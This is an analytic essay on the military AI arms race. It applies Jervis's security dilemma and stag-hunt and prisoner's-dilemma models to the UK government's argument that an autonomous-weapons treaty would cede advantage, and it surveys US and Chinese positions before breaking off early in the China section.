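# The military AI arms race and the argument that regulation gives up strategic advantage

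## Military AI, arms races and the security dilemma

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. The United States, China, Russia and many smaller states are developing it, and for about ten years diplomats have argued over whether a treaty should restrict some of it. Governments that resist binding rules often argue that rivals will not keep them, and that a state that does will lose its edge. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) names this fear as one obstacle to regulation by any single country. The reasoning predates AI and comes from game theory and the study of arms races. It is easier to judge once a few disputed terms are defined.

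### Weapons and advice

Simmons-Edler and colleagues list some of the systems that armed forces had developed, shown or fielded by 2024, including the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target; an uncrewed American submarine; an Indian robot for guarding borders; and several software packages for headquarters staff. These systems are of two kinds, and most of the legal debate concerns only one of them.

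An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A clear example is the Phalanx, a gun mounted on a warship that detects incoming missiles and fires at them faster than a sailor could. In a submission to the UN, the United States said its own definition is meant to cover the Phalanx and the larger Aegis system, both in use for decades "without controversy".

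A decision-support system, such as the US military's Maven Smart System, is software that recommends targets or actions to a human who makes the decision. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, divide military action into three stages. Leaders decide to start an operation, commanders choose targets during it, and operators then use particular weapons against those targets. Maven is used in the second stage. Humans accept or reject its recommendations and pass the accepted targets to operators, whose weapons may or may not be autonomous.

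The line between autonomous weapons and advisory software is less clear in practice. Horowitz and Kahn treat autonomy as a matter of degree, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that advisory software can shape a decision to kill without carrying it out. Still, it matters which kind of system a speaker means, because a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Maven or similar software.

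International humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. A commander who uses an AI-guided weapon has the same duties as one who uses artillery, and governments disagree about whether those duties are enough.

They have had that disagreement mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The treaty has 128 states parties (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026), and they decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Their November 2026 conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short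 of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

### Arms races and the security dilemma

An arms race is a competitive military build-up in which rivals respond to each other and arm faster than normal. Two states that replace old equipment in the same decade, each for its own reasons, are modernising in parallel rather than racing. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats the difference between parallel modernisation and a reciprocal build-up as one of the factors that decide whether arming leads towards war. Rivals that respond to each other, but whose military budgets grow at the usual rate, are in an ordinary rivalry.

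*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of the literature, found that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition in general because AI is a technology with many uses, not a weapon system. It also found that they agree the competition could include an arms race in military applications. Whether present military spending amounts to one is disputed.

States can end up in an arms race even if none of them wants a war. The political scientist John Herz gave the classic explanation in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them have to worry about attack, so they acquire power to be safe. This makes their neighbours less safe, the neighbours prepare for the worst, and the first group then has more reason to be afraid. This cycle, which Herz called the security dilemma, can start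 without an aggressor.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states rarely have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would put Britain at risk of conquest, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was right about the German threat to Britain but had overlooked the British threat to Germany.

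The security dilemma gets worse because a government that is sure of its own peaceful intentions tends to assume that its rival is sure of them too, and so takes the rival's alarm as proof of guilt. Jervis gives the example of a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, where US Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues.

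Jervis also described the opposite mistake, which is to treat an aggressor as a state acting out of fear. Better mutual understanding will not save a state that faces a real aggressor. British leaders in the 1930s knew about spirals of mutual fear, mistook Hitler for an insecure statesman with limited grievances, and tried to conciliate him when he wanted conquest.

### Offence, defence and software

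Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. Jervis split this into two questions. One is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces, which mostly affects arms races. If it takes less, a state can restore its safety by adding less than its rival added, so each reaction is smaller than the last and the build-up dies down. The other is whether, given both sides' existing forces, it is better to strike first or to wait, which mostly affects crises.

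The second condition is whether offensive and defensive forces can be told apart. A line of forts, for example, can keep an enemy out but cannot be used to invade. When the difference is clear, peaceful states can recognise one another by what they buy, aggressors give warning because they must first acquire the means of attack, and a treaty has an obvious target in the weapons useful for attacking. Jervis combined the two conditions to describe four worlds.

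| | Offence has the edge | Defence has the edge |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Arms races likely, strong reasons to strike first; close to Europe before 1914 | Dilemma persists in a milder form; close to most of history |
| **Forces can be told apart** | No dilemma, but attack can still pay; aggressors give warning | Safest |

It is unclear whether software favours attack or defence. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* judges that current evidence may favour defence. In computer security, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools which find software flaws for defenders may also find them for attackers, and that the balance can shift unpredictably. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that a single balance can be usefully defined, because the term can refer to the likelihood of attack, the extent of damage or the effort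 involved. Earlier weapons were also hard to assess. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses held that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had returned the advantage to defence, but Jervis reported that closer study allowed no firm judgement.

One can also doubt how informative the first condition is. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack. The states did best when defence had a strong advantage, as Jervis would expect. But as the advantage of offence grew, their welfare first fell and then partly recovered, so a shift towards offence need not leave them worse off.

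Leaders act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defense. In 1914 most of them believed that attacking would bring quick and easy victory, but trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Beliefs about military AI have been tested less than theirs were. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) argued that uncertainty about either how armed forces will use AI or how powerful it will become is enough to worsen an existing dilemma. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that policymakers who cannot tell what a system will do in battle may overestimate it for fear of spending too little.

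Software does badly on the second condition. The hardware that carries it can still be informative, since a gun bolted to a ship's deck has a much shorter reach than a long-range bomber. But a program that recognises vehicles in camera images will work in a drone that guards a border and in one that hunts behind enemy lines. Photographs of the aircraft reveal little about the code, and an update may change what the aircraft can do far faster than a factory could build a new one. Jervis's warning period depended on procurement being slow and hard to hide.

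On 4 September 2026, before the United Nations expert group in Geneva adopted its report, its chair put on record that the agreed description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do. The group had considered proposals based on the designers' purpose but had not adopted them. Under the agreed wording, a weapon meant for defence and a weapon meant for attack fall into the same class if they can do the same things.

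Jervis thought that even where forces look alike, a state's arms spending gives some evidence of its intentions. This evidence, too, is weaker for AI because AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", in the words of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Rivals are therefore likely to reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Military AI thus seems to belong in the top row of the table, but nobody has yet shown in which column.

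### Two games

Jervis used two simple games to ask when states in this position can cooperate. Suppose two states each choose between restraint in military AI and racing. Each state scores every outcome, giving higher scores to the outcomes it prefers. In the tables, a state's own score comes first and its rival's second.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for a state is to race while the other holds back.

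| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Race** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets a payoff of 4 from racing and 3 from restraint. If its rival races, the state gets 2 from racing and 1 from restraint. Racing is better by one point either way, so the state does not need to guess what its rival will do. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back.

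The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if any one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. In an arms race modeled this way, joint restraint is every side's first choice.

| Stag hunt | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The better choice now depends on *p*, the probability that the rival restrains. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If *p* is 0.6, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.6. If *p* is 0.4, restraint is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so even a state that prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome will race.

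The threshold rises as the consequences of holding back alone get worse. Suppose that being the only one to hold back means defeat, so its payoff is −2 instead of 1. Restraint is then worth 6*p* − 2, and it beats racing only when *p* is above 0.8. Jervis argued that this fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. States that can withstand being cheated can wait to see what a rival does, but a government that believes a lead in military AI would decide a war will demand near certainty that its rival will hold back before it accepts any limit.

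Whether reassurance can work depends on which game the two sides are playing. In a stag hunt, anything that raises *p* helps, such as inspections, open demonstrations of new systems, or an agreement divided into small steps so that each side can check the other before taking the next. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, none of these measures changes the rival's best choice, because a rival certain of our restraint still gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. Only a change in the payoffs will help, such as a penalty that takes more than one point from the lone racer.

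Repetition can supply that penalty. Suppose the same two states play indefinitely, and each responds if the other races by racing in every later round. A state that cheats gains one point in that round (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). If a state values each round at a fraction *d* of the round before, those losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), so cheating brings no net gain when *d* is at least one half. This assumes that the other state notices the cheating, which is a big assumption when the cheating involves software.

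Outside observers cannot tell which of the two games states are playing just by watching them arm. Mutual racing is a stable result in both games, because a state whose rival is racing does better by racing too. A race will start even if only one state has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. That state will race whatever its rival does, and the rival will follow, though it would have preferred joint restraint.

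Governments seldom say whether they think they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Jervis found an unusually explicit ranking of outcomes in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author, W. G. Nicholson, wrote that Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built a line and would be much worse off if Russia alone built one. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. As Jervis noted, the memorandum omits the case in which neither side builds, which is needed to tell the two games apart. If Nicholson had ranked that case above building alone, Britain would have been in a stag hunt and would have had a reason to talk to Russia first. The claim that a rival is bound to race is similarly incomplete, because it doesn't specify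 whether the rival would race because it wants the lead or because it expects us to race.

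## The argument that binding rules give up military advantage

Britain's Ministry of Defence expects its rivals to ignore new limits on military AI, and ministers have cited that expectation in opposing a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their reasoning, the advantage argument, is that binding rules make a law-abiding state lose military advantage to rivals that break them. It combines a view of the technology, found in British defence papers since at least 2019, with a view of how rivals behave.

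### "Battle-winning" technology

British officials use "battle-winning" for a capability that they expect to decide engagements. In the foreword to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Technology Framework* (2019), a guide to technologies that the ministry considered essential to modernising the armed forces, Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, wrote of transforming military capabilities "to achieve battle-winning impacts". Officials chose seven families of technology for that purpose, including AI, which they grouped with data science. They were more careful about whole wars, writing that the nations best at exploiting technology "may have a decisive edge in future conflicts".

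The phrase then entered national policy. In 2021 the UK Government's *Global Britain in a competitive age*, a review of foreign and defence policy better known as the Integrated Review, promised at least £6.6 billion for defence research, including research into "AI and other battle-winning technologies". These words appear twice in an annex of spending commitments, as a label, with no supporting argument.

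In the House of Lords debate *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* on 25 May 2022, Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, argued that a country could support international regulation without abandoning the military potential of AI. He complained that the Integrated Review, which he correctly identified as the source of the phrase "battle-winning technologies", had put AI in "the unhelpful context of a race".

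The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) followed three weeks later and made "battle-winning capability" part of the department's vision. Wallace wrote in the foreword that AI in the hands of adversaries was a threat and that Britain must not "cede them a vital advantage". Officials also predicted that these adversaries, because of their appetite for risk, would probably use AI in ways that Britain would consider unacceptable on legal, ethical or safety grounds. To show what AI could already do, officials described a 2021 exercise in Estonia in which British soldiers used machine learning to process terrain data and plan faster.

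These arguments support adopting AI quickly, but a government could accept them all and still sign a treaty on autonomous weapons, because software that helps a brigade plan is not a weapon. The case against a treaty needs further arguments, which ministers gave when a parliamentary committee pressed them.

### The Lords committee and the ministry's reply

On 7 September 2023, James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, warned the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that Britain would "lose the competitive edge against our adversaries" unless it bought equipment faster (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He preferred to leave regulation mainly to international humanitarian law, because states already understood and supported it, and he advised against overly tight definitions. When the committee asked about defences against autonomous weapons, Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes,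 who appeared with Cartlidge, replied that "it is a race" and that Britain would have to keep pace.

The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. In a summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, and wanted it to prohibit systems that could not comply with humanitarian law. The committee left open whether the instrument should be a binding treaty or a non-binding clarification of existing law. It was also surprised that the government had no working definition of autonomous weapons, and asked it to adopt one.

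In February 2024 the UK government rejected a House of Lords committee's proposed definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon and declined to back a new legal instrument. The proposed wording was close to the usual definition, a weapon that needs no more human input once someone has activated it. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the Ministry of Defence said that people in the international debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban. It said a definition would therefore be "a threat to UK Defence interests, and at the worst possible time", given the war in Ukraine.

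The ministry's more technical objection was that the committee's definition depended on what a system could do, regardless of the controls its users applied. A drone might have the software to attack by itself even if its operators always kept that function switched off. The ministry wrote that under such a definition, "even systems prevented from displaying any autonomous behaviour in practice" could be banned.

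The ministry said that Britain opposed weapons without meaningful human control, but that potential adversaries had made no similar commitment and were "unlikely to be as responsible". It said they would use "international pressure and legal instruments to constrain legitimate research and development" while pursuing unsafe uses of AI themselves. The ministry said it had seen this in "other domains" but did not name one. It argued that Britain therefore needed to keep its "freedom of action", and that this would not reduce protection because existing law already prohibited the conduct that worried the committee.

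The ministry had earlier told the committee that it was avoiding a definition because a narrow one could soon be out of date and might hinder international discussions. By February it was worried that a definition would cover too much. The two worries are compatible, but only the second concerns military advantage.

### The debate of April 2024

The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, said that states which wilfully disregard international law could use a definition to constrain responsible nations' research. For the same reason, according to Hansard (2024), the official record of Parliament, the government did not support swiftly agreeing an international instrument, which "would be a gift to our adversaries". Minto did not distinguish between a binding treaty and the non-binding text that the committee would also have accepted. His objection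 applies much better to a binding treaty, since a non-binding text would not legally restrict research.

Earl Attlee, who agreed with the ministry, described in the debate how a rule could lead to defeat in battle. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators. Jamming makes a drone useless if it needs a human's approval before it attacks, but not if it can choose its own target. Attlee said that a country fighting for its survival, if it had such autonomous drones and had signed no treaty, "would have to use that fully autonomous capability" or else lose the war or suffer heavy casualties.

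Attlee had opened with a warning about the same weapons. He imagined a drone finding an enemy battalion whose vehicles are parked close together in the open, without camouflage, while the crews sit around campfires. A competent officer who had read the intelligence reports would see that the unit had given up, but a drone might miss this and attack men whom the law protects. Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the committee, said that Attlee had in a sense argued against himself. The two examples are compatible, though, because a weapon may be dangerous to use and more dangerous to lack when the enemy has it. A country in that position would gain a good deal from an agreement that the enemy kept.

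Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces, sat on the committee and advised three companies with an interest in defence AI. He conceded that rules would constrain Britain in ways that "patently will not trouble many of our potential enemies". Without rejecting the rules, he concluded, according to Hansard, that Britain would be "mad not to proceed" with AI despite this disadvantage, and he asked the minister not to let undue caution get in the way.

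The Earl of Erroll, whose view was closer to Minto's, said that many countries pay lip service to humanitarian law and use it to "shackle us, who tend to obey it". His example was the treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. Britain had joined it, but some serious military powers, including an ally, had not. Yet Erroll said he agreed with the treaty "absolutely" because of what the weapons do after a war, so even he accepted that a one-sided ban could be worth losing some military advantage.

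Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, answered that reports of AI-assisted targeting in Gaza showed how urgently states needed an instrument. Browne repeated a committee witness's warning that vagueness helps unscrupulous actors, who can build autonomous weapons without calling them that. Clement-Jones asked how new international law would threaten British defence interests. Minto, short of time, promised to reply by letter.

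### From Starmer to Burnham

After Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, its ministers continued to argue for speed. On 10 June 2026 the defence secretary, John Healey, and four other leaders of British defence, including the chief of the defence staff, signed a letter to the whole department. In the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), they wrote that Britain must "adopt and exploit AI faster than our adversaries" or lose its operational advantage. They said the Strategic Defence Review, the government's 2025 defence plan, had already set out this imperative. Koopman (2026), in *UK defence chief*, reported a similar warning from the country's most senior officer, who thought Britain risked losing conflicts unless it adopted AI much faster.

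The letter called for AI to be "applied responsibly and ethically" and promised a legal and ethical framework for its use. It did not discuss treaties. Healey resigned a day later because he thought a draft investment plan fell well short of what defence needed, as *John Healey resigns as defence secretary over funding battles* (Alencar, 2026) reported. That summer Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and the defence post went first to Dan Jarvis and then to Wes Streeting, according to *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), a review of the year by the campaign group Drone Wars UK.

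The new government still uses its predecessor's language about military AI. On 24 August 2026 Burnham signed an agreement in Kyiv that gives Britain access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian store of battlefield images for training AI. The UK Government announced the agreement in *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*. The collection contains camera and infrared recordings of millions of objects, including tanks, artillery and infantry. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, that Britain might use the data for decision support and to identify targets. In September Britain also entered a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, saw the two deals as deepening Britain's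 commitment to military AI, and urged the government to add mandatory testing and help shape international governance.

The announcement of the Ukrainian agreement does not mention a treaty, so it neither repeats nor withdraws Minto's argument. The ministry's 2024 reply is still the best source for the reasoning.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the ministry's reasoning has four premises and a conclusion.

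1. AI decides battles.
2. Rivals will not comply with a treaty that restricts it.
3. A definition of autonomous weapons would catch legitimate research and lawful systems.
4. Existing humanitarian law already prohibits what should be prohibited.
5. So a treaty would burden only law-abiding states and cost them military advantage.

The first two premises are factual predictions. The third is partly factual but also depends on how diplomats draft the text. The fourth combines a reading of the law with a judgment about how much protection people in war should have, and battlefield evidence cannot settle that judgment.

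The first premise claims more than the argument needs, because a restriction on AI could hurt even if AI doesn't decide battles. If autonomous weapons were merely useful, a one-sided ban would still be a disadvantage that the government would have to weigh against the benefits. The premise is also too loose, because a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict only some military AI. The taskforce that the Ministry of Defence announced in its June 2026 letter will combine intelligence, track radio signals and other electromagnetic activity, automate plans, and operate swarms of uncrewed systems. Only the swarms would clearly risk falling under such a treaty, so evidence that AI speeds up planning doesn't show that a ban on autonomous weapons would lose a war. Attlee's example of jammed drones is the right kind of evidence, because the feature that makes the difference there is the one a ban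 would forbid.

The argument depends most on its second premise. Without it, a treaty would bind both sides, and the conclusion that the treaty burdens "only" the law-abiding would be false. The premise covers several kinds of behaviour that call for different responses. A rival might refuse to join, but its refusal would be visible, and negotiators can guard against it by having the treaty take effect only once certain named states have ratified it. A rival might also join and cheat in secret, which is harder to deal with, especially when the cheating consists of software. Or, as the ministry fears, a rival might promote a treaty to hold back countries that obey the law.

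Ministers offered little evidence on which of these to expect. The best evidence in the debate came from Lord Stevens of Birmingham, who, according to Hansard, pointed out that more than 50 countries had endorsed a 2023 political declaration on responsible military AI, while Russia and China had not. Their absence suggests reluctance, but it is weaker evidence of whether either would cheat on a treaty it had helped write. A state that meant only to lull its rivals could have signed the declaration and given up almost nothing, because it was non-binding.

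The Phalanx, the anti-missile gun mentioned earlier, is carried by British warships and is a good example for the third premise, though the ministry did not use it in its reply. Cartlidge told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that the gun was not fully autonomous because a commanding officer must decide to activate it. The committee's definition begins after activation, so on a natural reading it would make the Phalanx fully autonomous. A ban with that wording could take away a gun that protects sailors. The description that experts in Geneva agreed on in September 2026 also depends on what a system can do, as the ministry had feared.

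But defining a weapon as autonomous would not in itself ban it. The committee wanted to prohibit only weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law, and the ministry acknowledged that the committee did not intend a wider ban. According to Lord Hamilton of Epsom, another member, even the Stop Killer Robots campaigners told the committee that their demands did not apply to Phalanx. Drafters can exempt defensive guns of this kind. It would be harder to exempt a drone whose autonomous mode is switched off, because an inspector who found it in a warehouse could not tell how its owner meant to use it.

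The third premise matters more than it first appears to, because Minto also told the Lords that Britain did not possess fully autonomous weapons and had "no intention of developing them". If a treaty prohibited only those weapons, as the ministry defines them, Britain would give up nothing that it planned to have. It would lose something only if the treaty also covered systems that it does want, which is the third premise, or if it later changed its mind. The ministry's phrase "freedom of action" suggests that the second possibility also matters. A government can reverse a policy quickly if a war goes badly, whereas leaving a treaty takes longer and reduces other countries' trust in that government. In Attlee's example, a country that had not bound itself by treaty could switch on the autonomous mode when the jamming started.

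This is probably the argument's strongest form, because it can hold even if Britain does not want autonomous weapons now and the treaty is well written. But it assumes that Britain could build and test the weapons in time, which is difficult if it really has no programme to develop them.

The conclusion could hold even if the fourth premise were false. If humanitarian law left a serious gap, a treaty that filled it would still deprive Britain of whatever advantage the forbidden weapons offered, though the government would now have a benefit to weigh against that loss. The premise therefore supports the decision to refuse a treaty more than the claim that a treaty gives up advantage. It also has to be combined with the third premise. A treaty that simply restated existing law would take nothing from a country that already obeys that law, so any loss has to come from prohibiting something that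 is lawful today.

The same argument would apply to humanitarian law, which also burdens mainly the law-abiding because, on the ministry's account, Britain obeys it and likely enemies often do not. Yet no minister concluded that Britain should abandon it. The Ministry of Defence said in 2024 that only a safe and responsible approach would fit the values of the British public and allow it to develop the AI it needed. Copinger-Symes had similarly told the Lords committee that soldiers will not use equipment they do not trust. Unequal compliance is therefore not enough reason to reject a rule. The ministry also has to show that this particular rule's disadvantages would outweigh its benefits, which depends on how much the forbidden weapons matter in battle.

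### One-sided and mutual limits

Much of the argument's force comes from treating a treaty as a promise that Britain would make alone. In both games described earlier, a state whose rival races does better by racing too. This is a sound objection to giving up an important weapon unilaterally, even if the state would have preferred joint restraint.

A treaty instead offers a chance of joint restraint, so an objection to it has to be about how likely that restraint is. Here the first two premises reinforce each other. In the stag hunt, a probability of 0.6 that the rival will comply is enough to make signing worthwhile if complying alone would bring a disadvantage short of defeat. If complying alone would mean defeat, the threshold rises to 0.8. A government that believes AI decides battles can therefore reject a treaty even if it thinks its rival would probably comply, whereas Minto's "gift"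 implies that cheating is almost certain.

A country that expects to win an arms race may also prefer racing to a mutual limit, even if it trusts its rival completely to keep to it. Minto told the Lords that the government was determined to use AI "to preserve the strategic edge", and the June 2026 letter described Britain as well placed to be second only to the United States among its allies in adopting military AI. These statements are consistent with wanting to stay ahead as well as with fear of falling behind. Inspections could reassure a government that fears being cheated, but they would not give a government that wants to keep its lead a reason to sign.

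Britain has accepted some limits before its rivals did. It promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it uses AI, without waiting for the other nuclear states, which it has asked to make the same promise. Minto's statement that Britain would not develop fully autonomous weapons is also unilateral, though it is a policy and not a legal obligation. The government will evidently restrain itself alone when it sees little military value in what it is giving up, or when it can change its mind later.

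## How the United States, China and Russia describe the race

British ministers seldom name the adversaries they expect to break a treaty, though Russia and China are the obvious candidates. Officials in both countries and in the United States have published accounts of military AI. All three governments expect AI to change how wars are fought and tend to present their own programmes as responses to other countries' programmes, but they disagree about what the rules should be.

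### The United States

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In his memorandum to senior commanders and officials, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), he predicted that AI would redefine military affairs within ten years and several times called this change a race. He used the phrase "AI arms race" only once, when telling programme managers to buy systems whose parts they can replace quickly.

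Hegseth announced seven projects. Swarm Forge pairs combat units with technology experts to find new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network will develop AI agents that help commanders manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about foreign technology into weapons "in hours not years", and GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models. The other three cover simulation, deterrence and office work. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not affect most of these projects.

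Hegseth wanted to loosen the Pentagon's own rules. He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He told the department that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not fully do what people intend. New contracts with AI suppliers must allow "any lawful use", so suppliers cannot forbid uses that the law permits. If suppliers can impose no conditions and officials can waive many internal rules, the law is the main limit left on what the Pentagon does with AI. The memorandum does not mention treaties, but it makes them more important, because a treaty would change the law.

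Hegseth wrote that the United States was already ahead of its adversaries and had to build on that lead, but he didn't name any rival country.

President Trump referred to rivals more directly in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wrote that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy while competitors went on using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He did not name the competitors or give an example, so it is unclear whether he based the charge on weapons in service or on weaker evidence, such as doctrine.

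Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, read this memorandum and an executive order of the same month as a turn towards caution. Parts of the memorandum support that reading, since Trump required military AI to be reliable and controllable, held commanders accountable for its use, and ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But he also promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The caution is about keeping American systems under the control of American commanders and does not extend to agreeing limits with other countries.

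In the autumn Trump spoke of AI mostly as a contest with China. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. The next day Trump told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On 26 September, after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, he said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would rather not combine efforts with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Yet he and Xi had just agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

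In Ireland, Trump allowed that guardrails were possible but blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces", as Superville and Tang noted. By November his tone had softened a little, and he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

Trump was talking about AI in general, so these remarks are only indirect evidence of military policy. They also don't show whether he would accept a limit that bound both countries equally, since by refusing to "open it up" he may only be refusing to share technology. Still, a president who thinks the winner in AI "wins" has a reason to prefer a lead over parity, and in the prisoner's dilemma that preference is enough to prevent joint restraint.

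Three days after his remark about brakes, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. One organisation in the armed forces now has the mission of enabling an "SI-First" military, according to Soldier Systems (2026). Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and deals with internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Mahmood objected in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026) that it does not regulate autonomous weapons or legally compel the companies to act.

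Both objections are accurate, though an agreement with companies was unlikely to include rules about armies. The agreement's audits cover the risk that models will help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. A company could pass these audits and still supply models to the Pentagon for any lawful use.

### The two-year lead

Mahmood also wrote that "US policymakers" want to extend the American lead by up to two years before they negotiate with China, but named none of them. The figure probably comes from Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who led policy on China and AI in Joe Biden's National Security Council. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, McGuire estimated in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that much tighter export controls could widen the lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He returned to the subject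 in *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which the Council published during the September summit. Mahmood's column repeats some of that article's sentences almost word for word.

McGuire no longer works for the government, and the two-year lead was a forecast of what export controls could achieve, not a condition for starting talks. McGuire was willing for narrow talks on safety to begin at once, as long as they did not cover export controls. The column therefore does not show that the Trump administration is waiting for a two-year lead.

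McGuire presented the race as a route to a treaty. He argued that states have limited strategically critical technology only when they were already roughly equal or when one of them had concluded that it could not win. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. On McGuire's account, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted those terms because he had decided that his country could not afford to continue the arms race. McGuire argued that Chinese leaders still think they can catch up in AI, so the United States should widen the gap until they give up hope, and then negotiate.

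That history is weak evidence for a forecast about China. It comes almost entirely from one pair of states, and in the clearest case of a state accepting defeat, that state's economy was in serious trouble. Chinese leaders might react to a wider gap by trying harder to close it, as McGuire believes they already do by using smuggled chips and copying American models. The lead is also in general-purpose AI models, and an army that is behind in those can still be ahead in mass-producing drones.

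Other American sceptics doubt that arms control suits AI at all. According to an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank in Virginia, arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, but AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over its inputs: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. On this view, a wider lead would not make a treaty any more practical. The essay also quotes the Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy, which refers to a "decent peace" with China, so official American aims are more modest than the talk of dominance suggests.

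### China

Chinese officials present their country as behind in the race. In a 2019 white paper on national defence, they accused the United States of pursuing "absolute military superiority" through new technology and new forms of organisation. They admitted that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. They also warned of "technology surprise" and said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

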